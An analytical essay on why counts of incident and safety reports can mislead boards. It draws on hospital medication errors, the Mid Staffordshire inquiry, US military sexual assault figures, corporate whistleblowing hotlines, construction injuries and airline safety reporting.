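The Sydney researchers watched 180 nurses give drugs 7,451 times. They saw at least one administration error in 27% of these cases, and none of the errors had an incident report. Observers at the children's hospitals recorded 2,883 administration errors, 144 of them associated with harm, and also found no reports. A board at any of these hospitals could have seen zero reports of the observed errors, however many there were.

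### Hospital-acquired Covid infections

Infection data allow a rough check across many hospitals. HSJ, a trade journal for NHS managers, compared the infection incidents that English acute trusts reported in 2020–21 with NHS England's separate count of Covid cases probably caught in hospital. Patient Safety Learning (2021) summarized the results.

The reports covered every kind of infection over twelve months, while the Covid count covered one disease over the last seven of those months. There should therefore have been more reports than Covid cases. Nationally there were, with almost 59,000 reports and about 36,000 cases. But about a third of trusts reported fewer infections of all kinds than they had Covid cases, and some reported very few.

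These trusts almost certainly failed to report some infections, unless they covered several patients in a single report. The other trusts may also have failed to report some, because their reports of other infections could hide missing Covid cases. The national total looked complete despite large gaps in reporting at individual trusts.

The published summary does not show whether the trusts with fewer reports had more cases, so it can't establish an inversion. But a severe outbreak could well have caused one by infecting more patients while leaving staff less time to write reports. Helen Hughes, the charity's chief executive, said staff had described this lack of time, and warned that the data could create "a false assurance about the extent of harm".

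### Asking staff whether anyone reported

A survey can estimate the propensity to report without a separate count of events. The NHS Staff Survey has asked people who saw an error, near miss or incident whether they or a colleague reported the last one. The share who say yes probably overstates the propensity.

Staff can answer only about events they noticed. If 90% said yes but staff noticed 22% of events, as with serious prescribing errors in Sydney, the true propensity to report would be about 20%. Events that many people saw also count more in the answers. Suppose five nurses see a patient fall and one of them reports it, while a sixth nurse alone sees a wrong dose and tells nobody. Five of the six nurses would truthfully answer yes, although staff reported only one of the two events.

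About half of NHS staff do not return the survey, which adds more uncertainty. If 90% of respondents said yes, and the other half of the workforce had seen events just as often, the share for all staff could in principle be anything from 44% to 95%.

Figures in Patient Safety Learning's review of the 2025 results suggest that staff at some types of trust report safety problems more readily than staff at others, though the review does not address this question. About 76% of staff at community trusts said their organization acts on reports, compared with 55% at ambulance trusts. About 30% of community staff could not say that they felt safe to speak up, compared with 46% of ambulance staff. If a regulator compared reporting rates between the two types, the difference would probably reflect staff confidence in reporting as well as hazards.

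### Sexual assault reports in the US military

The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, regularly publishes an estimate of reporting propensity, which is the number of sexual assault reports divided by the number of victims estimated from a confidential survey. Its officials have long argued that more reports show greater confidence in the system (WOKV, 2026).

According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026), the services received 7,998 reports in the year to September 2025, down from 8,195 the year before. Of these, 6,843 were from active-duty members reporting assaults during their military service. Survey results implied that 20,492 active-duty members had experienced unwanted sexual contact that year, so the number of reports was 33% of the estimated number of members affected, up from 25% in 2023. WTOP's *Reports of sexual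 assault in U.S. military declined for third straight year* (2026) reports that the Pentagon welcomes the higher ratio because it wants victims to feel able to come forward.

The Department of War's *Appendix C* has earlier figures:

| Year | Estimated victims | Reports by service members | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 26,000 | 2,828 | 11% |
| 2014 | 20,300 | 4,744 | 23% |
| 2016 | 14,900 | 4,794 | 32% |
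| 2018 | 20,500 | 6,053 | 30% |
| 2021 | 35,900 | 7,260 | 20% |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 7,266 | 25% |
| 2025 | 20,500 | 6,843 | 33% |

Between 2012 and 2014, the estimated number of victims fell by about a fifth while reports rose by two-thirds. Anyone watching only the reports would have thought the problem was getting much worse. But from 2016 to 2018 both numbers rose, and from 2023 to 2025 both fell, so a board could not have fixed the indicator by simply reading it backwards. (The department changed its survey measure in 2021, so the estimates before and after that are not comparable.)

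The latest increase in the ratio is weak evidence of growing trust. Reports fell by 6% between 2023 and 2025, and the ratio rose only because the estimated number of victims fell by 29%. Some of the reports also concern assaults from earlier years, so when assaults fall quickly, these late reports can push the ratio up even if victims are no more willing to report.

The survey also asks victims whether they reported. *2025 Workplace Experiences Survey* (Klauberg, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) found that 34% of female victims and 16% of male victims had done so, statistically unchanged from 2023. Weighted by the estimated number of victims of each sex, this comes to about 25%, well below the official 33%. The survey could have missed a modest improvement, and the share of women who would trust the military to protect their privacy did rise from 38% to 41%. But victims' answers do not support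 an increase as large as the official one.

Protect Our Defenders, a campaign group, cautions in *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026) that fear of reporting, rather than fewer assaults, may be driving the numbers. Fear of making an official report would lower the estimate from a confidential survey only if victims also became less willing to take the survey or answer it honestly. In that case, the ratio of reports to estimated victims would be badly misleading. If there were still 29,061 victims in 2025, as in 2023, but the survey undercounted them, the true ratio would be about 24%, slightly lower than in 2023, while the official figure rose to 33%.

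The Army and Navy figures for 2025 are a small example of inversion. The Army had 2,479 reports and about 6,900 estimated victims, a ratio of 36%. The Navy had fewer reports (1,927) but more estimated victims (about 7,300), a ratio of 26%. The survey estimates are uncertain enough that the Army may have had more victims, but the Navy's lower number of reports is poor evidence that it had fewer.

### Cost and events that leave no record

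Record reviews are expensive and slow. The Dutch study needed 55 doctors, who finished reviewing the records of patients from 2004 in October 2006. It also found fewer than one matching staff report per hospital. At a reporting propensity of 2%, a hospital would have to find about 500 injuries to match 10 reports. Few hospitals could therefore measure with any precision their own propensity to report serious injuries, and hardly any could do so for each ward.

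A smaller review can still estimate the hazard rate, which is what the board wanted to know. Sari and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider routinely reviewing samples of records. A board that did this would no longer need to measure harm by the number of reports, and could use the reports to learn about causes.

Some events never enter the records that reviewers read. The 21 incidents that Sari and colleagues found only in staff reports were all minor, and a near miss that a nurse corrects in time may not appear in the notes. Other workplaces may have better records of such events. At an AI company, for example, outside evaluators with access to internal logs might find incidents that staff had not reported. Concerns are harder to count, because an engineer who thinks a deadline is unsafe and keeps quiet may leave no document for a reviewer to find. Only a confidential survey or interview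 could then show that the concern existed.

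## Whether more reporting makes an organization safer

Staff report only a small share of the harm that record reviews find, so boards understandably want them to report more. An extra report protects people only if someone uses it to remove a hazard. Comparing wards or hospitals can't show whether extra reports reduce harm, because places with more reports differ in other ways. Better evidence comes from studies in which someone changed how staff reported, or acted on the reports, and then measured harm.

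### Trials that try to raise reporting

*Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Evans and colleagues, 2007) describes a controlled trial in six South Australian hospitals. The trial compared 10 units that received a package of changes with 10 that did not. The package combined intensive education, several ways to file a report, changes in how the hospitals managed reports, and more feedback. The two groups were not equivalent at the start, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomized one.

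The trial's aim was to raise reporting rates and change the types of incident that staff reported, and its main outcome was the reporting rate. It can therefore show whether such a package makes staff report more, but not whether it reduces harm to patients. Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* also concerns efforts to increase the number of reports, although their stated purpose is to learn from errors and improve care.

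A trial that used reports to measure harm could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a ward has 12 events a quarter and staff report a third of them, so the hospital receives 4 reports. A campaign raises the share reported to two-thirds, and the hospital uses the extra information to cut events to 9. It now receives 6 reports, a rise of half, even though harm has fallen by a quarter. To detect the improvement, researchers would need an independent count of events before and after the campaign.

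### What hospitals did with the reports

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, reviewed 43 studies, 30 of them from the United States or the United Kingdom. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding incidents, such as reading patients' records, and gave no strong evidence that reporting works better. The other 35 examined what changed because of the reports.

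The quality of this evidence is fairly low. Many of the studies are retrospective accounts of improvement work in a single department, and nine of the 43 don't define "adverse event". Stavropoulou and colleagues chose studies for their relevance and did not grade them with a standard quality checklist, so the number of studies is little indication of how strong the evidence is.

Almost all of the 35 studies describe some correction to a procedure, such as a new label or a bar code, but few measured the effect on patients. Twelve describe staff training, but only one gives evidence that it directly reduced errors. The table shows some of the studies that measured a result.

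| Setting | Change made after staff reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British children's hospital | Two people check each dispensed drug | Medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year |
| Hospital where falls were the most common incident | Staff assess patients' risk of falling | Fewer falls that caused fractures |
| Australian anesthetists | Guidelines for two procedures with frequent problems | Significantly fewer adverse events in both |
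| Secure hospital in Wales | Flexible staffing and therapy groups, after reports showed when violence peaked | Significantly fewer reported incidents over two years |
| Canadian teaching hospital | Teaching sessions on incompatible blood transfusions | No change |

The fracture result is the most persuasive, because a broken bone needs treatment and is hard to hide. The Welsh hospital's result depends on staff reporting violence as readily at the end as at the start, but they are often the victims and so have good reason to keep reporting it. The drop at the children's hospital was about four errors a year, which could be due to chance.

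Some changes probably reduce danger even if nobody can measure the effect. A surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital gave "good catch" awards to staff who reported hazards and helped prevent them. Of the improvements linked to 29 awards, 25 were still in place when the researchers published their results. One was to remove vials of highly concentrated heparin, so that nurses could no longer pick one up by mistake. But other safety projects were running at the same time, so the researchers could not attribute any change in safety culture to the awards.

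Trinity Health, a larger American hospital group, introduced a reporting system in its hospitals. Its death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, then fell by 26%. Here too, the researchers conceded that they could not credit the system alone, because the group had several improvement efforts under way.

Ten of the 35 studies suggest that reporting changed the organization's culture or basic assumptions about safety, but Stavropoulou and colleagues concluded that none of the ten had enough evidence to show this. They also found little evidence that reporting systems improve patient outcomes, though they think this may be partly because of measurement difficulties. The review therefore gives a board little reason to expect that more reports will reduce harm, but it doesn't show that reporting is useless.

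The review suggests that reporting is more likely to help where everyone agrees on what counts as an incident, as with blood transfusions and drug reactions, and where clinical teams run the system themselves and can act on what they learn. It also cites an estimate that put the cost of a British reporting system at the equivalent of 1,184 health service employees filling in forms full-time.

None of the studies explicitly examined whether reporting systems help identify problems in managers' decisions, such as how they allocate money and staff. Managers have the most reason to ignore reports of these problems.

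### Macrae's argument and the reply

Carl Macrae, the critic of ever-higher reporting targets, thinks hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's system. In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations, most of them only of historical interest. Airline reporting was useful because airlines had decades of practice in investigating serious incidents and fixing their causes. In Macrae's view, hospitals built databases equivalent to those filing cabinets but lacked comparable investigators.

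If a report is mainly a prompt to investigate, the tenth report of a problem adds little to the first beyond showing that the problem hasn't been fixed. Macrae therefore sees repeat reports as a sign of poor learning.

Large numbers of familiar reports can also hide a new problem. Suppose a safety team can properly investigate 20 reports a month and picks them at random. If it receives 40, it has a 50% chance of investigating a given report of a new kind of failure. If it receives 200, the chance is 10%.

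A team with a good method of sorting reports would do better than that. In *Author response*, Macrae summarizes a published reply in which Huw Williams, Alison Cooper and Andrew Carson-Stevens described advanced methods of analysis that can reveal the causes of common events and help hospitals decide what to investigate. Macrae agrees that these methods can be valuable, but answers that in many healthcare settings, collecting and analyzing large quantities of data still distracts from the collaborative work that should follow.

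The Welsh hospital's experience supports both sides. The hospital could see when violence peaked only because staff had reported many similar incidents, so repeat reports can be informative. But the analysis was useful because the hospital then changed its staffing. Once an organization understands a problem, solving it helps much more than collecting another hundred reports about it.

Repeat reports also complicate the meaning of a high count. A lasting hazard, such as an unfilled post, keeps producing reports until someone removes it:

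expected reports about a lasting hazard = reports per day × days until someone fixes it

If a nursing shortage leads to one report every five days, a shortage that lasts 30 days produces 6 reports, and one that lasts a year produces 73. The hazard and the staff's willingness to report are the same in both cases, so the twelvefold difference comes entirely from how long managers take to act.

### Understaffing reports at Mid Staffordshire

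Between 2005 and 2008, many patients at Stafford Hospital in England received appalling care. Some lay in soiled beds or got no help eating or drinking. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by Robert Francis, held the board of the trust that ran the hospital primarily responsible. The board had imposed savings year after year without checking how they affected care, and the hospital had too few nurses.

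Staff had reported this repeatedly. The trust gave the inquiry a spreadsheet of 1,772 incidents from 2005 to 2009 in which staffing levels were recorded as a factor, although the yearly tables in the inquiry's annex add up to 1,756. There were 88 in the first three months of 2007, or about one a day. In one report, a nurse described being the only trained nurse on a ward where patients needed 11 bed baths, four blood transfusions and a chemotherapy treatment, and being unable to give them the care they needed.

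Very little of this reached the directors. When Helen Moss became director of nursing in December 2006, about eight months of complaints and incident reports had not been entered into the system. Philip Coates, the doctor in charge of clinical governance, said that central committees tended to look at overall figures and send matters back to departments without following them up. The board received a summary of "top themes". The inquiry thought directors probably never had enough detail to see how constant the reports of short staffing were.

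Staff often heard nothing after filing a report, and they were sometimes discouraged from citing staff shortages as a factor. One emergency doctor knew of cases where a manager had downgraded an incident that the reporting clinician considered serious.

The trust eventually hired more nurses, but the reports do not seem to have made the decision more urgent. A review that Moss organized found the trust about 120 full-time nurses short, nearly 13% of its nursing workforce. The board received the review in March 2008 and approved £1.15 million of the £1.7 million that the review recommended spending immediately, then added £0.7 million in May. The trust did not reach the recommended number of nurses until about the beginning of 2011.

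Meanwhile, the reporting system looked like a success. Moss told the inquiry that the trust had been making good progress on governance, and one of her reasons was that "we were seeing increased reporting". The Healthcare Commission, then the national inspector, confirmed that the trust's governance met its standards. According to Coates, the trust could appear compliant by having systems for incidents and complaints, even if they were ineffective.

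### When the reports fell and rose

The annex to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry lists the staffing reports by ward, so they can be compared with other evidence. Patients and relatives who spoke to the Healthcare Commission raised more concerns about nursing on Ward 11 than on any other ward. Wards 10, 11 and 12 also had some of the hospital's highest rates of pressure sores in January 2008.

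| Year | Staffing reports, whole trust | Wards 10, 11 and 12 | Ward 11 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 381 | 116 | 66 |
| 2006 | 336 | 76 | 45 |
| 2007 | 332 | 21 | 9 |
| 2008 | 272 | 28 | 2 |
| 2009 | 435 | 80 | 22 |

A director who saw only the last column would have thought by 2008 that the shortage on Ward 11 was almost over. The evidence on nursing numbers and pressure sores makes that unlikely. The trust's count of nurses, midwives and health visitors had fallen from 719 in 2004/05 to 617 in 2006/07. Staff may have given up on reporting, since some felt that their reports went into a "black hole". The trust also reorganized its wards during this period, which could explain part of the fall. (The inquiry cites a Healthcare Commission figure of nearly 200 reports from these three wards, well below the annex's total of 321, so the ward figures are not exact.)

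In 2009 the number of reports across the trust rose by 60%, while the number of full-time nursing posts it funded rose from about 902 at the start of that year to 986 at the start of the next. The Healthcare Commission had published a damning report in March and the trust had changed its leaders, so staff may have become more willing to report shortages or more hopeful that someone would respond. Reports of understaffing peaked while staffing was improving, so a board that read the peak as a worsening shortage would probably have been wrong.

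The large total doesn't show that the trust was open, either. In the 2007 staff survey, it was among the worst fifth of acute trusts for the percentage of staff who reported errors, near misses or incidents. Staff can file hundreds of reports a year about one problem and still be unlikely to report problems in general.

Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, said she had seen colleagues falsify patients' waiting times but did not speak out at first. She was afraid, and because her earlier incident forms had gone unanswered, she was convinced that nobody wanted to know. When she did complain, colleagues threatened her, and others later told her that her experience had deterred them from raising concerns.

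When nobody acts on the reports, a high count mainly shows that a hazard has persisted and that some staff are still willing to report it. Having these reports is better than silence, because an inspector can read them later, but a board should not count the volume as an achievement.

### Measuring the response separately

A board can measure how its organization responds to reports separately from how many it receives. Suppose two departments each receive 60 reports in a year. In one, the reports concern 50 different problems, and managers fix 40 of them. In the other, 57 of the reports are repeats because they concern only 3 problems, and managers fix none of them.

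The inquiry recommended that staff who file a report have a right to feedback, including what action followed or why none did. A board could therefore measure the share of reports that received such an answer within a set time. It could also track how long serious problems remain unfixed, and how often staff report a problem again after managers have declared it solved.

Managers can also manipulate these figures by closing reports without fixing anything. At Stafford, line managers decided whether to send an incident to senior managers for investigation, even if it might reflect badly on them. In one case from February 2008, a patient in septic shock waited three hours for antibiotics, and nobody at the trust investigated until the National Patient Safety Agency asked for the details.

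Macrae recommends the usual arrangement in aviation, in which an independent safety team runs the reporting system and answers directly to the board, and managers must account for the improvements they make. Such a team could sample closed reports each quarter and ask the people who filed them whether the problem is still there.

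## Company hotlines, workplace injuries and airlines

Companies, building sites and airlines also collect counts that can fall either because people are safer or because they keep quiet. Some of these counts are easier to check against outside evidence than hospital reports are, because an airliner crash or a death on a building site is almost impossible to hide.

| Setting | What the count contains | Outcome compared with it | Relationship |
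|---|---|---|---|
| American company hotlines | Events and concerns, mostly not about safety | Lawsuits, settlements and fines | Weakly inverted |
| American construction, by state | Injuries that employers recorded | Deaths | Inverted |
| Major American airlines | Incidents and non-fatal accidents | Passengers' risk of death | No clear relationship |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Events and concerns | None | Untested |

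### Company hotlines

Many companies run a hotline where employees can report misconduct anonymously. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million of these reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. They measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them.

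Workplace safety was only one of several subjects, along with accounting, harassment, business integrity and theft. The main results combine reports of events, such as thefts, with reports that are closer to concerns, such as doubts about the accounts.

The two researchers summarized an earlier version of the study, with data from over 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies that used their hotlines actively tended to be older and more profitable, and to have fewer employees. Companies whose accounts showed signs that managers were adjusting reported profits used their hotlines less, as did companies with rules that protect managers from shareholders. The working paper, as quoted in Internal Auditor, also links rapid growth and weak internal controls to lower use. A director might expect more misconduct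 at many of the companies that used their hotlines less.

The summary also gives the change in later legal trouble that went with one standard deviation more use of the hotline:

| Period after the reports | Pending material lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The published abstract confirms the direction of these results for the number of reports but gives no percentages. It adds that companies with more reports also had fewer and smaller government fines. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* has slightly different one-year figures, 3.8% and 9.1%, so the estimates seem to have changed between drafts. The often-quoted 6.9% and 20.4% are best treated as approximate working-paper figures.

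The lawsuit result is small, even taken at face value. A company that would otherwise have 20 pending lawsuits would have between 18 and 19. A relationship this weak can be detected across a thousand companies and still be useless for judging one of them.

### Good management and other explanations

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if misconduct drove both. They think this is because reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues.

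Good management could produce the same pattern, because a well-run company may both encourage hotline use and give people fewer reasons to sue. Suppose half of all companies are well managed and have 25% fewer lawsuits than the rest, and management quality has a correlation of 0.5 with hotline use. One standard deviation more use would then go with about 6.9% fewer lawsuits, even if no report prevented one. The settlement result is harder to explain this way, because well-managed companies would have to pay about 60% less. Welch told Financial Advisor that larger and more profitable companies have more resources for governance, including hotlines. Researchers can adjust for profits and size, but those capture only part of how well a company is managed.

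This problem matters most to a board that hopes to reduce lawsuits by getting more reports. A board that only wants a warning could still treat a hotline that gets few reports as a sign of bad management, if the relationship were stronger.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, although they don't depend on anyone using the hotline. Suppose two companies each have 20 cases of harassment. One receives reports of 15, resolves most of them and faces one lawsuit, while the other receives reports of 5 and faces three lawsuits. The company with more reports has fewer lawsuits, although both had the same amount of harassment. Pending lawsuits may also have begun years before the reports that supposedly reduced their number.

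The US Department of Justice may cut a company's fines by up to 95% if the company had a properly functioning hotline when the alleged misconduct took place, according to ProMarket. Prosecutors also consider whether a company has a hotline when deciding whether and how to charge it, as Soltes notes in *The Difficulty of Being Good*. A busy hotline is better evidence of a working system than a silent one, so companies with many reports might pay less for the same offense.

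The data came from a hotline provider, so the study covers only that provider's customers. The industry has also promoted the results. NAVEX, a hotline vendor, published a paper on the research by the writer of Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018), who disclosed that NAVEX paid for the work. *Holy Grail* lists fewer complaints to outside regulators as one of the findings, but the researchers' own summary makes the much weaker claim that they found no evidence of more complaints. None of this is a reason to doubt the basic data, since a vendor can't easily influence who sues its customers.

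NAVEX called more reporting "generally a good thing" when it announced a record median of 1.86 reports per 100 employees in North America for 2025. That claim goes further than the research can support. A rise in one company's reports could still come from a new fraud or an abusive manager.

The case against aiming for zero reports is stronger. In an article for NAVEX, Stubben and Welch write that many executive teams told them this was their goal, which a company can achieve by not telling employees about the hotline. They cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. A faulty hotline can also keep the count low. Research that ProMarket describes found hotlines with faults that hindered reporting, such as directions to the wrong website, though most companies responded promptly once they received a report. A board whose hotline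 receives few reports could start by having someone file a test report.

### Injuries that employers do not record

An injury normally enters a company's records only after the worker reports it to the employer and the employer records it. Safety climate, roughly how employees currently perceive an organization's safety culture, could affect both steps.

Tahira Probst and colleagues examined how many injuries were missing from company records in 2008. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, they found that 81% of eligible injuries went unreported in organizations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% in organizations with a good one. The first group therefore reported 19% of its injuries and the second 53%. Applying those shares to some invented injury rates shows how easily the count could mislead a board:

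| Company | Injuries per 100 workers | Reported injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Good climate | 10 | 5.3 |
| Poor climate, equally dangerous | 10 | 1.9 |
| Poor climate, twice as dangerous | 20 | 3.8 |
| Poor climate, three times as dangerous | 30 | 5.7 |

A company with a poor climate would need about 2.8 times as many injuries as a company with a good one before its official figures looked worse. For any smaller difference, the indicator is inverted and the more dangerous company looks safer. A 2.8-fold difference would be large for two companies doing similar work but ordinary between a building contractor and a software company. Recorded injuries may therefore still identify the more dangerous industry while misleading anyone who compares competitors.

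The same gap affects research on whether a good climate prevents injuries. Earlier studies linked strong safety climates with lower injury rates, but *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) points out that they rarely allowed for differences in how dangerous the industries were. That omission could exaggerate the link, but underreporting would hide part of it if companies with a good climate report a larger share of their injuries. Their real advantage would then be larger than the records show.

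For *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, Probst (2015) later surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organizations instead of using company records. Supervisors' enforcement of safety predicted unreported accidents more consistently than the organization's overall safety climate did. As with Edmondson's wards, a company-wide average might miss the teams where people keep quiet. But employees described both their supervisors and their own reporting, so someone with a grievance could have described both unfavorably.

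The 2023 systematic review *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* also found that underreporting is common, particularly among low-paid ethnic minority workers and in workplaces with poor psychosocial conditions. Estimates vary with how underreporting is measured, so the 81% and 47% figures can't be assumed to hold at other companies.

Research in Italy and the United States has found that workers are less likely to report accidents when they feel less secure in their jobs. A company that announces layoffs may therefore see its injury count fall while smaller crews take on more work. Workers may also leave injuries unreported to keep a particular job. US Army soldiers did not report 49% of their injuries to medical staff, most often because they feared for their careers or wanted to avoid formal limits on their duties.

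### Deaths and injuries in construction

Employers can seldom hide a death, so death counts provide a check on accident records that doesn't depend on workers' willingness to speak. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that recorded accidents and deaths moved in opposite directions. Two later studies found the same kind of inversion across American states.

The first, by John Mendeloff and Rachel Burns, covered construction from 2003 to 2008. According to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), states with few recorded injuries and many deaths tended to be in the South, with lower wages, weaker unions and less generous compensation for injured workers. States with many recorded injuries and few deaths were more often in the West and carried out more workplace inspections.

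In *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, Mendeloff and Gray (2020) compared 24 states over a longer period, 1996 to 2014. They counted injuries serious enough for a worker to miss days, do restricted work or move to another job. States with higher injury rates tended to have lower death rates (correlation −0.37). Georgia's employers recorded injuries at half the rate of Wisconsin's, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high.

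With 24 states, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so −0.37 falls slightly short if each state counts once. The correlations for the two halves of the period were stronger, at −0.45 and −0.44. Finding the pattern in both halves makes chance a less likely explanation, although the halves aren't fully independent because state policies and habits stayed much the same.

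One objection is that deaths and injuries have different causes, such as falls from roofs for deaths and bad lifting for back strains. Mendeloff and Gray left out most deaths from transport and violence, which cause 25–30% of construction deaths but only about 5% of the injuries they counted. They also reply that unrelated causes should give a correlation near zero, not a negative one. Another possible explanation is that some states do more heavy construction, which kills more people. But the negative correlation was even stronger among specialty trades contractors, the largest part of the industry.

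They think the most likely reason is that employers who suppress injury reports also tend to be less committed to safety. Compensation rules probably contribute too. In states where injured workers must wait seven days for benefits, recorded injury rates are 30–40% lower than in states with a three-day wait. A worker with a sprain that will heal within the week gains little by reporting it.

Generous workers' compensation gives workers a reason to report injuries, and the RAND summary suggests that the higher premiums it brings may give employers a reason to prevent them. States with better benefits could then have higher reporting propensity and lower hazard rates, which is the combination that inversion requires. Inversion could therefore occur even if no workers were afraid to report injuries.

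The inversion has misled people in a policy debate. When the US government proposed requiring employers to run safety programs in 1999, opponents pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon had such rules and also had above-average rates of lost workdays. They ignored that all three states had death rates well below average.

Mendeloff compared the results with hospital error reporting, where more reports often mean more honesty and more chances to learn. The comparison is fair, but a board shouldn't assume that companies within a state follow the same pattern as states do. Two contractors in Atlanta face the same compensation rules, so those rules can't explain why one reports more than the other. Few companies have enough deaths to run the check on their own figures.

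### Incidents and deaths on airlines

Airline safety analysts often add incidents and non-fatal accidents to their figures because fatal crashes are rare. They reason that whether a dangerous event kills anyone is largely a matter of chance, so an airline with more of these events should eventually have more deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000).

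They measured danger as the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. They added up the share of passengers killed in each crash, so that a crash that killed a fifth of them counted as 0.2, and divided the total by the number of flights. For the established national airlines, the total was 6.63 over 44.7 million domestic flights between 1987 and 1996, a risk of about one in 6.5 million.

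Barnett and Wang then compared this risk with rates of non-fatal events at major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996.

| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents together | −0.21 |
| Accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents | −0.34 |

Airlines with more of every kind of event had slightly lower death risks. Barnett had already noted in *Up Where We Belong* (1997) that removing minor events, which should have improved the indicator, made it worse.

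The order of the correlations does not fit another inversion caused by suppressed reports. An accident in this table involved a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, which crews and airlines can hardly conceal. Minor incidents are easier to leave out, so suppression should give them the most negative correlation, but theirs is the least negative.

Chance is a better explanation. The established airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in ten years, and USAir accounted for more than half of the total loss. Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% probability that one airline would have a share at least that large even if all were equally safe. USAir's death risk was about five times the other airlines' combined rate in this decade, but only about one-fifth of it in the previous decade. An airline's death risk over a few years is therefore mostly luck, so nothing should correlate strongly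 with it. Even with ten airlines, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

These data therefore show no relationship rather than an inverted one. Deaths in air crashes measure the harm directly, unlike the English mortality ratios, but there were too few deaths to reveal a moderate relationship in either direction. Barnett and Wang conclude that non-fatal events are valuable for preventing accidents but do not help to measure how safe an airline currently is.

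By the mid-1980s, the major domestic airlines were reporting twice as many incidents and accidents per flight as in the early 1970s, while passengers' risk of death had fallen by two-thirds. A regulator who judged safety by the report rate would have thought flying had become twice as dangerous. Better recording may have raised the count while better aircraft and training reduced deaths, but we can't tell from the two trends alone how much each contributed.

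Flying has since become safer, which would make the test even harder to repeat. In the safest group of countries, one passenger died for every 33.1 million boardings between 2008 and 2017, according to Barnett's later research in Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020). At that rate, an airline with 100 million boardings a year would average about three deaths a year, but it would have none in most years and perhaps a hundred or more in a year with a major crash.

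### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation also has a voluntary system much closer to staff safety reporting, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report unsafe events or hazardous situations, so it covers both incidents and concerns.

In 1975 the FAA opened a reporting program that received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. The cause was obvious, since the FAA enforces the rules that pilots might be admitting to have broken. The airline pilots' union said that the FAA could not be the one to receive the information and proposed NASA instead. NASA's system opened in April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month in its early days, an increase that surely did not come from flying becoming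 more dangerous.

A report can also protect the person who files it. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a license if the violation was accidental and not a crime, the reporter has had no violation in the past five years, and the report arrives within ten days. This protection makes people more willing to report, but unevenly, because someone who may have broken a rule gains more from it than someone who only noticed a badly lit taxiway.

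The FAA warns that the reports should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends. Some people in aviation don't know the system exists, some groups are more motivated to report than others, and people use their own judgment about whether an event was serious enough to report. Nobody investigates most reports to check their accuracy. The FAA still considers them very effective for identifying hazards and the precursors of accidents. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* relays a similar caution from NASA that a set of 50 drone reports can't show how common a problem is because people submitted them voluntarily.

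The system's own figures show why the warning is needed. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts the average for 2023 at 8,841 reports a month, about 22 times the early level. Air travel grew over those decades, but passengers' risk of death fell, so growing danger is a poor explanation for the increase. Annual intake fell by 39%, from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

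A new reporting channel can change who reports as well as how many people do. Air traffic controllers had filed about 1% of the reports until late 2009, when the system began receiving copies of reports from a separate program for controllers. Their reports then jumped to about 10% of the previous total, according to Flight Safety Foundation. To anyone tracking problems by occupation, this would have looked like a sudden rise in air traffic control problems.

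NASA tried to get around these limits by surveying pilots about safety-related events, whether or not they had reported them. In principle, this could have supplied the independent count that voluntary reports lack. But a 2009 assessment concluded that the survey data should not be used to measure rates or trends either (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) calls fatality and fatal accident rates the most important long-term measures of aviation safety, but notes that they may respond too slowly to show whether a new program or new equipment has changed the risk. Automatic records can fill part of this gap. According to the FAA, flight data recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. The recorders also log drops that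 pilots don't report.

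## Dividing reports by headcount or activity

Incident systems usually give numerators without denominators. A hospital director may learn that 30 patients fell last quarter but not how many could have fallen. If falls rise to 36 the next quarter and the hospital has a fifth more patients, the risk to each patient hasn't changed.

Dividing the number of reports by headcount or activity adjusts for differences in size and workload, so a large organization can be compared with a small one, or a busy year with a quiet one. It doesn't adjust for how willing staff are to report, so a low rate, like a low count, can mean either few safety problems or little reporting.

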